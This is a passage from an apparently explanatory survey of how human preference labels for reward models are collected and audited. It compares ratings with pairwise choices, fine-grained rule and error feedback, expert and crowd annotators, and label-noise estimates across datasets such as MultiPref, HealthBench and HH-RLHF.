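Kaufmann and colleagues repeated the training with 30 random splits of the data and tested the models on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark. Using agreement raised the average score by 3.0 points over plain Bradley-Terry training. It also matched the plain method's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. Using stated strength raised the score by only 0.6 points, which could easily be due to chance. Using the time taken to answer did not help, perhaps because annotators were also filling in other parts of the form.

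A control with the comparisons in random order improved accuracy on held-out MultiPref pairs but not on RewardBench 2. Some of the improvement within MultiPref therefore comes from the shape of the penalty, while the gain on RewardBench 2 seems to require real information about strength.

Differences in data and method may explain why stated strength helped NVIDIA but did little here. MultiPref has only two levels of strength, and the method can learn only from comparisons to which the same annotator gave different levels. NVIDIA had three levels and averaged three people's answers. After filtering, those people nearly always favored the same response, so the average mostly reflected how strongly they preferred it, with less noise than one person's answer.

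Measuring agreement also costs more. MultiPref already had four votes per pair, but a project that collects only one would have to pay for the others, and the savings from needing 30% fewer pairs wouldn't cover them.

The two signals can also mean different things. On the necklace question, two annotators might strongly prefer the short answer and two the long one. The even split would suggest a weak preference, even though all four annotators have strong ones. A small score gap is still reasonable if the reward model has to serve everyone, and it would correct the tendency Zhang and colleagues found for reward models to score one answer well above the other in contested pairs. But a developer who wants to adapt answers to different users would need the individual votes.

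### Conflicts between ratings and choices

In HelpSteer2, annotators' scores and preferences mostly pointed the same way. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, found much more conflict when different people used each format. They recruited 26 annotators on Mechanical Turk to judge responses from Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model. Thirteen rated single responses from 1 to 7. The other 13 saw responses in pairs and chose the better one or "equal". The researchers combined three people's answers for each item and compared the results on 500 pairs:

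| | Chose "equal" | Chose Response 1 | Chose Response 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ratings | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Higher rating for Response 1 | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Higher rating for Response 2 | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The ratings and choices matched on only 40.6% of pairs, so Bansal and colleagues describe the two formats as inconsistent about 60% of the time. In most of the mismatches, though, one format gave a tie and the other a preference. The two formats favored opposite responses on 14.2% of pairs.

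Even this may have more to do with people than with formats, since two groups using the same form would also have disagreed. Among annotators who chose between responses, the researchers compared one person's answer with the majority of three others, and gave half a point when only one side said "equal". Agreement was 62.7%. Scored the same way, the table above gives 40.6 + 45.0/2 = 63.1%, so the ratings agreed with the choices about as often as one annotator agreed with others using the same form.

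The match isn't exact, because three people's combined answers should be steadier than one person's. The format may still explain some of the conflict. When annotators rated the two responses side by side, their ratings conflicted with the separate ratings on 58% of pairs, so switching from choices to numbers didn't bring the answers closer together. The annotators' explanations don't suggest a simple cause either. For one pair, people choosing between responses liked the denser one and found the other dull, while people rating them marked the denser one down. In another case the paper describes, it was the raters who favored density.

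Bansal and colleagues also trained reward models on ratings and choices from GPT-3.5. Each reward model picked the best of 64 Alpaca responses to a prompt, and people judged the winners against those of an older OpenAI model. The table shows how much the reward models raised Alpaca's win rate, in percentage points:

| Reward model trained on | When people chose between responses | When people rated responses |
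|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| Choices | 11.2 | 4.3 |

The researchers conclude that each form of evaluation favors the model trained on the same kind of label. With 553 prompts, a win rate has a standard error of about two points, so the 0.7-point difference in the last column could easily be due to chance. The 5.9-point difference among people who chose is less likely to be. A project that evaluates its assistant with the same form of feedback it used for training may overestimate its progress.

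### Experts who used both formats

A cleaner test has the same people judge the same items in both formats. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, using Chinese paintings instead of AI responses. Fifteen specialists took part, five for each of three kinds of painting. Each specialist scored 50 paintings from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. After a two-day break, they compared 612 pairs of the same paintings on the same qualities.

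The researchers measured agreement between the experts' rankings with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for unrelated rankings to 1 for identical ones. They also converted the ratings to preferences and calculated Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two people.

| Measure | Preferences | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's W | 0.795 | 0.697 |
| Fleiss' kappa on the 612 pairs | 0.373 | 0.306 |
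| Pairs on which all five experts agreed | 42.4% | 28.7% |
| Correct order for a good, a medium and a poor painting | 92% | 86% |
| Total working time | 108 hours | 7 hours |

Kendall's W overstates the advantage of preferences over ratings, because each expert compared a painting with about 24 others but rated it only once, so a single mistake affected the rating more. The kappas are a fairer comparison, and they show a smaller advantage. The study comes closest to measuring accuracy in its test with good, medium and poor paintings, although experts decided the correct order through discussion.

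Part of the advantage probably comes from how the experts used the scale. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of 1s and 5s ranged from 10% to 81%, even though they could consult sample paintings for each level throughout the task. A strict expert and a lenient one can still choose the same painting from a pair. Comparing scores from the same expert also removes some of the effect of strictness, but if she gives nearly everything a 1 or a 5, most pairs within each group will be ties.

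All the experts rated the paintings before comparing them, so they knew the paintings better by the time they made comparisons. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this. They chose the order to keep the comparisons from influencing the scores, but having half the experts start with comparisons would have let them measure the effect of order.

The large difference in working time is mainly due to the number of pairs. The typical expert took 21 to 28 seconds per pair and 12 to 46 seconds per painting, so one comparison took no longer than two ratings. A preference dataset with two responses per prompt needs only one comparison per prompt, so collecting preferences shouldn't take much longer than collecting ratings.

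When a project has to rank many items, ratings seem to use experts' time more efficiently than comparisons. One expert's comparisons of paintings took about 7.2 hours and produced a ranking that correlated at 0.860 with the ranking from all five experts' comparisons. Three experts could rate the same paintings in about 1.4 hours in total, roughly a fifth of the time, and their ranking correlated at 0.910 with the one from all five experts' ratings. These correlations measure stability, not accuracy.

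It's unclear how far these results apply to AI responses. The preference format had its largest advantage on overall quality and artistic conception, which are matters of taste, whereas the factual accuracy of a response doesn't depend on what it is compared with.

### One rule at a time

To collect fine-grained feedback, researchers ask annotators about particular faults. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), Glaese, McAleese and colleagues used this kind of feedback to train Sparrow, a DeepMind chat agent that could search the web. They wrote 23 short rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice". An annotator received one rule, tried to get Sparrow to break it, and recorded whether it had. In a separate task, annotators chose the best of several replies.

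The researchers trained one reward model on the choices and another on the rule judgments. The second model takes a conversation and a rule as input and estimates the probability that the agent broke the rule. Because it is trained on all the rules, what it learns from one can help with another.

When annotators tried to make Sparrow break a rule, it did so in 8% of conversations. When the researchers used only the preference scores in training, people liked Sparrow's replies more, but it broke more rules. Adding the rule scores reduced violations while keeping most of the gain in popularity. The overall preferences evidently missed something that the rules captured.

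One likely reason, according to Glaese and colleagues, is that many annotators who compared replies had never done the rule task. They may have picked rule-breaking replies without knowing it. Including the rules in their guidelines might have solved part of the problem without a second form. But annotators would struggle to keep 23 rules in mind for every comparison, which is a reason to ask about each one separately.

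Even with narrow questions, annotators sometimes disagreed about whether Sparrow had broken a rule, partly because some rules were ambiguous and partly because annotators lacked the knowledge to check its claims. Asking about one rule per conversation also means that each rule gets fewer labels. To protect annotators, the researchers collected less data on rules about distressing content, and Sparrow did not improve on several of these, including those against stereotypes and insults.

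### Marked passages

Annotators can also identify specific faults in an answer. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had annotators check answers against supplied passages. The annotators marked irrelevant or repetitive text and false or unsupported claims, noted missing information, and wrote a corrected answer.

The researchers trained a separate reward model for each kind of fault. During training, the assistant received a relevance score after each clause, a factual score after each sentence and a completeness score at the end. Suppose one sentence of an answer wrongly says that water takes longer to boil at high altitudes, and the next correctly says that it boils at a lower temperature there. A low score for the whole answer discourages both sentences. With a factual score for each sentence, the false one can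 get −0.5 and the true one +0.5.

Giving feedback on each sentence instead of the whole passage can improve training even if the labels are no more accurate. Wu and colleagues tested this with an automatic toxicity detector in place of annotators. They trained GPT-2 to avoid toxic text, scoring it either once at the end of each passage or after every sentence. The worst toxicity score among four attempts fell on average from 0.192 to 0.130 with one score per passage, and to 0.081 with one per sentence. Both methods used the same detector, so the difference came from when it scored the text. The detector was also used to grade the results, which makes the improvement less certain.

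In both human and automatic evaluations, question-answering models produced fewer faults of all three kinds when trained on marked passages than when trained on preferences from the same group of annotators. The evaluations measured the same faults that the annotators had marked, so they may not show which answers users would like better.

When two annotators marked the same 300 answers, they seldom marked exactly the same words, but they agreed reasonably well on which sentences contained false facts. The researchers therefore ignored the exact boundaries of the marked text. They report that annotators agreed more on each kind of fault than on overall preferences, and attribute this to the more concrete definitions. Percent agreement would exaggerate this difference if few sentences contain errors, because two people would then often agree by chance.

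Annotators apparently took about six minutes per question for each task, whether comparing four answers in all six possible pairs or marking up and correcting a single answer. At this rate, an annotator could mark up and correct ten answers in an hour, or give preferences covering 40. Writing the corrections must have taken a good part of the time, so marking alone would be faster.

*LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) compared ways of evaluating long summaries. When annotators judged whether each small unit of a summary was faithful to the source, the standard deviation between their scores was 6.8 points out of 100, compared with 18.5 when they scored the whole summary. Judging only half the units saves time and produced a similar ranking of the summaries, with a correlation of 0.89.

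Averaging explains much of this. If an annotator misjudges 10% of 25 units at random, her total will typically be off by about six points, because many errors cancel out. She also doesn't have to decide how many points to deduct for one false clause.

More recent evidence is less favorable to marking errors. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2025 machine translation study by Song and colleagues, in which annotators agreed more when they judged two translations side by side than when they marked the errors in one. Seeing an alternative may help people notice what is wrong with a text. A form could combine the advantages of both methods by showing two responses and asking annotators to mark the errors in each, though this would take longer than either method alone.

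### Turning several judgments into one score

Reinforcement learning maximizes a single number, so a developer has to combine the separate judgments. Wu and colleagues used a weighted sum, as NVIDIA did with its attribute scores. Their three reward models conflicted, since adding a detail may make an answer more complete but less relevant, and different weights produced noticeably different assistants. The weights set the tradeoff between completeness and relevance in advance, whereas an annotator who makes an overall choice decides it for herself each time.

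Glaese and colleagues combined preferences and rules differently. When Sparrow chose among several possible replies, it used

score = σ(preference score − average preference score) × (product of the n rule scores)^(1/n)

where each rule score is the estimated probability that the reply follows the rule. Suppose there are 23 rules, and an otherwise average reply almost certainly breaks one of them. Its score for that rule is 0.05 and its other rule scores are 1. The second factor is then 0.05^(1/23), or about 0.88, and the reply's total falls from 0.50 to 0.44. It gets back to 0.50 if people would choose it over an average reply 57% of the time. A slight advantage in popularity can therefore outweigh a nearly certain violation, even of the rule against threats.

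A developer could use the lowest rule score instead, so that a single violation gives the reply a low overall score. But this makes the overall score more sensitive to errors in the rule scores. If each of 23 rules independently produces a false alarm on 2% of harmless replies, about 37% of harmless replies will trigger at least one false alarm.

Another option is to collect overall preferences for some of the same responses and choose the weights that predict them best. This requires fewer guesses, and the developer can limit the detailed form to a sample or to faults that overall preferences are known to miss. However, weights chosen this way also reproduce the annotators' biases. If annotators favor long answers, the best-fitting weight for verbosity may be positive, and the developer will have to decide whether users want the extra length.

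## Studies comparing expert and crowd annotators

A more detailed form doesn't help an annotator who lacks the knowledge to fill it in. Someone who has never studied number theory can't mark the false step in a proof that uses it, however the question is worded. Projects can hire experts instead, but experts cost more and often disagree with each other. Whether they are worth the money depends on which errors are in the project's labels and how the project defines "expert".

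### Three meanings of "expert"

| What makes someone an expert | Example | Errors it should reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the subject | A physician who judges advice about medicines | Accepting fluent but false claims |
| Practice at annotation | Someone who has compared thousands of responses under the same guidelines | Slips and uneven use of the scale |
| Closeness to the developer's intentions | A researcher who helped write the guidelines | Misreading what the project wants |

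Few annotators combine subject knowledge, consistent use of the rating scale, and an understanding of what the guidelines mean. A physician may spot a dangerous dose on her first day but use a five-point scale differently from week to week. The researcher who wrote the guidelines knows what she meant by "concise" but may miss the dangerous dose. Her familiarity with the project helps only when the guidelines set a standard for annotators to apply.

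Expertise doesn't remove genuine disagreement either. A jeweler knows a lot about necklaces, but that doesn't tell her whether a stranger asking about them wants the answer in two sentences or a numbered list.

### Professional translators and crowd annotators

Machine translation researchers faced the choice between expert and crowd annotators before developers of chat assistants did. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) describes an earlier project in 11 languages where crowd annotators scored machine translations higher than professional translators did and corrected very little.

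Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had both groups score the same news translations from a 2020 competition. For each of two language pairs, they compared ten versions of the text, most by machines and two or three by people. Crowd annotators and professional translators rated each passage from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). A separate group of professionals marked every error they found, up to five per passage. A major error usually cost five points and a minor one usually cost one, so lower totals are better. The table gives average scores for some of the translations from English to German, with each version's rank out of ten in brackets:

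| Translation | Crowd rating | Professional rating | Error points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human translation | 5.31 (1) | 5.16 (1) | 0.75 (1) |
| Second human translation | 5.20 (2) | 4.90 (2) | 0.91 (2) |
| Human paraphrase | 5.04 (5) | 4.32 (3) | 1.41 (3) |
| Best machine translation | 5.11 (3) | 3.95 (4) | 2.02 (4) |
| Worst machine translation | 4.85 (10) | 3.32 (10) | 2.99 (10) |

Linguists produced the paraphrase by rewording an existing translation as freely as they could. Crowd annotators ranked it below two machine translations, while professionals ranked it above every machine translation. Freitag and colleagues think the crowd favored literal translations because they are easier to check. For Chinese to English, the crowd gave a machine translation the highest score and ranked one of the two human translations seventh, while the professionals ranked both human translations above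 every machine translation.

The professionals put the paraphrase 0.37 points above the best machine translation, while the crowd put it 0.07 points below. The professionals rated each passage three times and the crowd only once, but the extra ratings do not explain this difference. They reduce only random error, which averaging over 1,418 passages had already made small. If single ratings had a standard deviation of one point, the standard error of each crowd average would be about 0.03.

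The error counts support the professionals, because about four fifths of the gap between the paraphrase and the best machine translation came from accuracy errors, such as mistranslated words, which are less a matter of taste than style is. The people who marked the errors did not give the ratings, but as fellow translators they may have shared some of the raters' preferences.

However, qualified raters did not always produce a good ranking. In the competition's own English-to-German evaluation, a mix of researchers and translators ranked the paraphrase last of the ten. They used a scale from 0 to 100 and rated fewer passages, which may partly explain the result.

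Professionals also disagreed with each other. In the English-to-German error marking, the harshest annotator gave 23% more error points than average and the most lenient gave 15% fewer. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) cites agreement between professionals of about 0.58 for English to German and 0.41 for Chinese to English, and describes this as significantly better than agreement under simpler rating methods.

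The translation study is good evidence that crowd annotators can share a bias that more labels won't remove. It is less clear how often this happens with preference labels, because a translator can check every sentence against the original, while many questions to a chat assistant have no such text.

### Expert and crowd labels in MultiPref

MultiPref allows a similar comparison for chat responses, because experts and crowd annotators judged the same 10,461 pairs. Miranda, Wang and colleagues introduced the dataset in *Hybrid Preferences* (2024), collecting two labels from each group for every pair. They recruited annotators through Prolific; Zhang and colleagues count 189 of them, while Kaufmann and colleagues count 227. Zhang and colleagues also report that education determined who was an expert, so MultiPref's experts have more formal education than its crowd annotators but not necessarily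 more practice at annotation.

Miranda and colleagues assumed that annotators within a group did not vary. Jha (2026) tested this assumption in *Whose Gold?* and found that the two experts gave different labels (A, B or a tie) on 50.1% of pairs. Jha doesn't report the same figure for the crowd annotators, so we can't tell which group was more consistent.

Each pair had only two experts, and on half of the pairs they didn't agree on a label that could be compared with the crowd's. Experts and crowd annotators favored opposite responses on 2.5% to 29.8% of pairs, depending on which rule Jha used to resolve splits. Jha therefore relies mainly on the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowd annotators. The groups gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs and picked opposite winners on 9.2%.

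These figures look like the effect of expertise, but ordinary disagreement between individuals could also produce them. Suppose that every annotator, expert or not, has a 65% chance of choosing the better response, a 20% chance of calling a tie and a 15% chance of choosing the worse one. The results would be close to Jha's:

| | MultiPref | Same chances for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts give the same label | 49.9% | 48.5% |
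| Groups that agree internally give different labels | 23.6% | 23.2% |
| Groups that agree internally pick opposite winners | 9.2% | 8.1% |

The close match is partly luck, since real pairs vary in difficulty, but it still means the 23.6% can't be read as a measure of expertise. A better test would be whether experts agree with each other more often than with crowd annotators. MultiPref includes each annotator's labels, so anyone could run this test.

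The experts and the crowd do seem to judge somewhat differently. Jha had three open-weight language models judge samples of the MultiPref pairs, and all three agreed more with the crowd than with the experts. The gaps were 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points, too large to be chance. This doesn't show that the crowd judged better, because MultiPref has no trusted answers to compare either group against. Jha suggests that the models may have learned crowd preferences in training, but didn't test this.

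Expert and crowd labels ranked the six models whose responses were in the dataset in the same order, but the models' win rates differed by up to 2.8 percentage points between the two groups. Jha estimates that shifts of this size would change the order of at least two models 28% of the time with six models and 86% of the time with ten, whose scores would be closer together.

None of these studies compared a reward model trained on expert labels with one trained on crowd labels, so the effect on training is unknown. Jha only conjectures that the differences between the labels carry over to training. Kaufmann and colleagues improved a reward model by using agreement among all four annotators, but that is evidence for collecting several votes, regardless of who the annotators are. A direct test would train two reward models on the same pairs, one with each group's labels, and compare them on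 questions with trusted answers.

Jha also compared the researchers who created MT-Bench, a benchmark for chat assistants, with experts they had recruited. This comparison comes closer to testing familiarity with the developer's intentions. On 246 items where each group agreed internally, the two groups gave different labels for 30.5% and picked opposite winners for 8.5%, or about 21 items. Individual disagreement could again account for much of this difference.

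### Experts who judged research reports

Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected expert preferences between long research reports written by AI systems for *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*. Their 16 annotators each had at least a master's degree and had shown in an interview that they could read long analytical texts critically. They judged reports on many topics but could skip pairs outside their expertise. "Expert" here means a well-educated, well-prepared reader rather than a specialist in the report's subject.

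Annotators had to match the researchers on at least 80% of 20 practice pairs before they could start. For each pair, they read both reports in full, compared them on four qualities and chose one, with no option to call a tie. The guidelines recommended 10 to 15 minutes per pair, and the researchers flagged any pair that took less than three. Gold questions made up 5% of the work, and anyone who fell below 80% on them stopped for retraining.

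Even so, two annotators agreed on only 71.4% of the 5,651 pairs. Fleiss' kappa was 0.428, and all three annotators agreed on 57.8% of the pairs, compared with the 25% expected from coin flips. Agreement was highest for law and regulation and lowest for the arts:

| Topic | Fleiss' kappa | Approximate agreement between two annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Law and regulation | 0.503 | 75% |
| Science and technology | 0.476 | 74% |
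| Daily life | 0.371 | 69% |
| Arts | 0.348 | 67% |

The last column assumes that annotators chose each side about equally often, which should be close to the truth because the researchers randomized which report appeared on which side. The order of the topics makes sense, because a reader can check a legal claim more easily than a judgment about a painter. But the gap is only about eight points, and even on legal topics, a quarter of the comparisons between annotators ended in disagreement.

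Part of the reason is that the pairs were hard. Lv and colleagues kept only the best two reports for each question, so that annotators would have to notice subtle differences. They used no crowd annotators, so we can't tell from the project whether the experts did better than other readers would have.

Lv and colleagues treat the 71.4% agreement rate as a practical upper limit for any model trained on these labels. The limit is probably higher, because the final label is the majority of three votes. If each annotator is right 83% of the time and errs independently, any two agree on about 71% of pairs, but a model that always chose the better report would match the majority label on about 92%. This calculation doesn't apply where the experts differ in taste, since there may be no better report.

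### Physicians in HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests how well AI systems answer health questions. Physicians read one response at a time and decided whether it met a written criterion, such as telling the user to seek emergency care. These yes-or-no judgments are not preference labels, but both depend on the same medical knowledge.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians of whether a response met a criterion. Two physicians judged nearly every case, and physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Because responses met the criterion 77% of the time, chance alone would produce about 65% agreement, so kappa is only about 0.36.

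HealthBench itself reports agreement between physicians of 55% to 75%, depending on the theme. These figures are lower, probably because its measure weights "yes" and "no" equally, so the many easy passes count for less.

Better screening of physicians would have reduced this disagreement very little. Differences in strictness between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their answers. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or on chance. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the judgments of seven physicians with unusual records, the disagreement rate fell by 0.06 percentage points.

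Matching cases to physicians' specialties had no visible effect either, but the test was weak because the researchers had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had received. A cardiologist may still judge answers about heart disease better than a dermatologist.

Missing information was a better predictor of disagreement. A separate group of physicians had sorted some of the prompts by the kind of uncertainty they contained:

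| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Suppose a parent asks how much ibuprofen to give but doesn't mention the child's age or weight. Even if two physicians both know the correct dose for every age, one may accept a response with a general dosing table while the other insists that the assistant should ask first. When medicine has no settled answer, physicians may find it easier to agree that the assistant should say so.

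The pattern doesn't prove that missing context caused the disagreement, because physicians applied different criteria to different kinds of prompt, and criteria about asking for context had the highest disagreement rate of any group (30.0%). The categories also explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. An experiment could test this by adding the missing details to a random half of the prompts. In the meantime, a project can reasonably fix incomplete prompts, or specify in its guidelines how a response should handle them, before paying for more expensive annotators.

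Physicians also disagree when no AI system is involved. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reached the reference diagnosis for 75.3% of breast biopsies, but for only 48% of those with borderline abnormalities. In another study they cite, pathologists repeated their own borderline diagnoses only 53% of the time when they looked at the same biopsies again. HealthBench has no repeated judgments, so it can't show how much of its disagreement comes from physicians who would change their own answers. Borgohain and Mariathas also cite a 2026 medical evaluation by Bedi and colleagues, which found similarly modest agreement among clinicians who scored responses on a scale, with an intraclass correlation (a relative of kappa for numerical scores) of 0.43.

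### Checking which group is right

Agreement among experts is weak evidence of whether they judge better than other people. Testing that requires both groups to label the same items, with correct answers determined by something other than their opinions. HealthBench, LEGALREWARDBENCH and NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference have no labels from laypeople or generalists to compare with the specialists'. The translation study is therefore the best direct evidence among these sources, and it favors the professionals.

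Programming would be a good subject for the next comparison of expert and crowd annotators. A project could show pairs of programs to software engineers and to annotators who don't program, then run each program on hidden tests to see which group more often chose the one that worked. The same approach would work for legal citations, since a researcher can look up whether a case exists and what the court decided, but it would work less well for the quality of a legal argument.

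Many kinds of writing can't be checked against an outside standard, and experts may be the wrong people to judge them. A physician can tell whether an explanation of a diagnosis is accurate but may overlook a term that patients don't understand. If the assistant is for patients, a project could ask physicians about accuracy and patients about clarity. An overall preference from either group would mix a judgment they are qualified to make with one they aren't.

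### The move towards specialists

Developers increasingly rely on specialists. NVIDIA used generalists for HelpSteer2 but specialists for HelpSteer3-Preference a year later. OpenAI recruited 262 physicians for HealthBench. Lv and colleagues, most of them at Tencent and Fudan University, required annotators to have a master's degree for work that earlier projects might have given to a crowd.

These decisions show what developers believe, but none of these projects measured what the specialists added. Their belief is plausible. Freitag and colleagues argue that inexperienced annotators can still provide a useful signal when translations are poor, but that their noise and biases may obscure it as translations improve. The same is probably true of chat assistants. Almost anyone can reject an incoherent answer about drug interactions, but it takes a pharmacist to notice one wrong interaction in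 a coherent answer.

At 10 to 15 minutes per judgment, specialists would need between 2,800 and 4,200 hours to make three judgments on each of Lv and colleagues' 5,651 pairs.

### One expert label or five crowd labels

Suppose an expert label costs $10 and a crowd label costs $2, so a project can buy one expert label or five crowd labels for the same pair. The expert is wrong 10% of the time. On ordinary pairs, each crowd annotator is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others. The majority vote of five crowd annotators is then wrong on 5.8% of those pairs, so the crowd labels are more accurate for the same money.

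Now suppose some pairs depend on a fact that the crowd doesn't know, and that the wrong response sounds more convincing. Each crowd annotator picks it 70% of the time. A majority of five picks it 84% of the time, so the extra votes make matters worse. The comparison depends on how many such pairs there are:

| Pairs that need specialist knowledge | One crowd label wrong | Majority of five wrong | One expert label wrong |
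|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| 5% | 22.5% | 9.7% | 10.0% |
| 10% | 25.0% | 13.6% | 10.0% |
| 20% | 30.0% | 21.4% | 10.0% |

With these numbers, the expert is the better choice once more than about one pair in 20 needs specialist knowledge. The threshold would be higher if experts made more mistakes or charged more. In a general collection of prompts, many pairs will be about everyday topics such as emails and recipes, and five careful crowd annotators may well produce more accurate labels than one expert.

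The crowd does even better when a project needs only training data, has plenty of pairs to label, and the errors are mostly random. For $10, crowd annotators can label five different pairs once each. By the earlier rough measure, those five labels are equivalent to 5 × (1 − 2 × 0.20)² = 1.8 error-free labels, while the expert's label is equivalent to (1 − 2 × 0.10)² = 0.64. This advantage disappears for pairs that depend on specialist knowledge, where crowd annotators make the same errors.

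Dividing the work between experts and crowd annotators is better than using either group alone. If 10% of pairs need specialist knowledge, and the project sends only those to experts and collects five crowd votes on each of the others, the overall error rate is 0.9 × 5.8% + 0.1 × 10% = 6.2%. The error rate would be 10.0% with experts on every pair and 13.6% with five crowd votes on every pair. All three approaches cost $10 per pair.

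It is difficult to identify the pairs that need an expert. Crowd annotators can flag questions they don't understand, but they may see no reason to do so when a false answer is fluent. Disagreement among them isn't a reliable signal either, because in this example all five choose the same wrong response on about 17% of the specialist pairs. Sorting prompts by subject before labeling is safer. A project can also have experts relabel a random sample of the crowd's work in each subject, then send the experts the subjects where the crowd's majority is wrong most often.

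## Audits of finished datasets and studies of annotators at work

Having experts relabel a sample of a crowd's work is one way to look for errors in labels that a project already has. A project can also train a model on the labels and look for the ones it contradicts, or put the same questions to the same annotators again. Each method produces a percentage that is easy to mistake for an error rate:

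| Method | What it counts | What it mistakes for noise | What noise it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabeling by other people | Labels that a second annotator doesn't share | Differences in taste | Errors that both annotators make |
| A trained model's disagreement | Labels that the model confidently contradicts | Unusual preferences, and choices that depend on something the model can't see | Biases that the model learned from the labels |
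| Repeated questions | Answers that an annotator changes | Reconsidered answers and near-ties | Consistent misreadings, and answers she remembers |

### Relabeling HH-RLHF

HH-RLHF, which Anthropic collected from lightly screened annotators, has only one label per response pair, so agreement between annotators can't be measured from the dataset alone. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) had three new annotators judge each of 1,000 pairs from its helpfulness section. They matched the original label 59% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha among them was 0.25, which means that two of them agreed on roughly 62% of response pairs on average.

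If every pair has a right answer and all errors are independent, the new annotators' agreement with each other implies that each was right about 75% of the time, and their agreement with the original labels implies that about 68% of those labels were right.

As with the similar estimate for InstructGPT, differences in taste would make this figure too high and shared errors would make it too low. Chew and colleagues had annotators look again at their inference labels, but nobody asked the original annotators to do so here, and by 2025 it was too late. Teams that want to know how much of the disagreement in their labels is noise should collect second labels on a sample while their annotators are still available to explain their choices.

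### Labels that a model contradicts

Pan and colleagues estimated the noise in five public datasets with Cleanlab, an open-source tool. Cleanlab compares each label with the prediction of a model that wasn't trained on that label, and flags the label if the model confidently predicts the opposite.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Labels checked | Labels flagged | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
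| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 118,251 | 1,702 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 5,957 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 125,334 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.77% |

The figures of 96% for HelpSteer and barely half for SHP don't measure how often the people behind each dataset were right. SHP had no annotators in the usual sense, since it infers preferences from votes on Reddit comments.

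One problem is that the method judges each response alone. For HelpSteer, Pan and colleagues split the helpfulness scores into two classes at the median. If the median is 3, a response that deserved a 3 but got a 0 stays in the same class, so the audit can't detect the error.

HH-RLHF has no scores to split. The number of labels checked is about twice the number of pairs, which suggests that each pair supplied a winner and a loser as separate items. But whether a response wins depends on the one it was paired with, which the model can't see. Suppose responses range evenly from worst to best, pairs are random, and annotators always choose the better response. A response that is better than 70% of the others wins 70% of its comparisons, so a model that predicts a win will be wrong 30% of the time. Averaged over all responses, even an ideal model would contradict 25% of the labels, even though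 every label is correct. The share would be higher if paired responses tended to be similar in quality. Cleanlab would flag fewer labels because it ignores less confident contradictions, but it would still flag many correct ones.

The estimate for SHP is close to what Cleanlab would report if the model had learned almost nothing, because random guesses disagree with about half the labels when two labels are equally common.

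A low estimate doesn't prove that the labels are good either, because the model learns any bias that the annotators share. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, whose biases may be consistent enough for another model to predict.

Flagged labels are more useful as a list of items to check than as an estimate of the error rate. Suppose Cleanlab flags 6% of a dataset, and annotators rechecking random samples find errors in 50% of the flagged labels and 8% of the others. The overall error rate is then 10.5% (0.06 × 50% + 0.94 × 8%), and most of the errors are in labels that Cleanlab did not flag. Pan and colleagues instead use the estimate to set the share of data that their training method ignores. For HH-RLHF, that would mean ignoring about 125,000 labels that no one has checked for errors.

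### Asking the same people again

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of whether people repeat their preferences. Participants compared pairs of responses to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Only one response in each pair drew on personal details about the participant. Participants rated one response much better or slightly better, or rated the two about the same. Three days later, ten of them rated some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier ratings.

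| First answer | Preferred the same response again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

A move from "slightly better" to "about the same" counted as a changed answer, but a move from "much better" to "slightly better" did not, so some of the changes are small. If every change came from independent slips, a repeat rate of 68% would mean that participants slipped on 20% of their judgments (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68).

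The sample is too small for a reliable estimate. Even if the 75 comparisons were independent, the true repeat rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 79%. The comparisons came from only ten people, so a few careless participants could have lowered the result considerably. The 15-point gap between strong and slight preferences has a standard error of about 11 points and may be due to chance.

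It is also unclear how far the result applies to hired annotators. The participants knew what they had wanted from ChatGPT, and the researchers had selected pairs with substantial differences. Both factors should have made the participants' answers more stable. But a person's view of whether a response should mention her job or family may easily change within three days, perhaps more than her view of whether a fact is correct.

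The researchers responded by using only the strong preferences, which made up 291 of the 673 judgments in which a participant preferred one response. This is reasonable for a test set, but it discards information that could be useful in training. By the rough measure for random errors, a slight preference with this repeat rate is worth about a third as much as a strong one, which is a reason to give it less weight. The result supports recording the strength of each preference and repeating some pairs, but 29 comparisons are too few to set the weights.

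### From non-attitudes to genuine preferences

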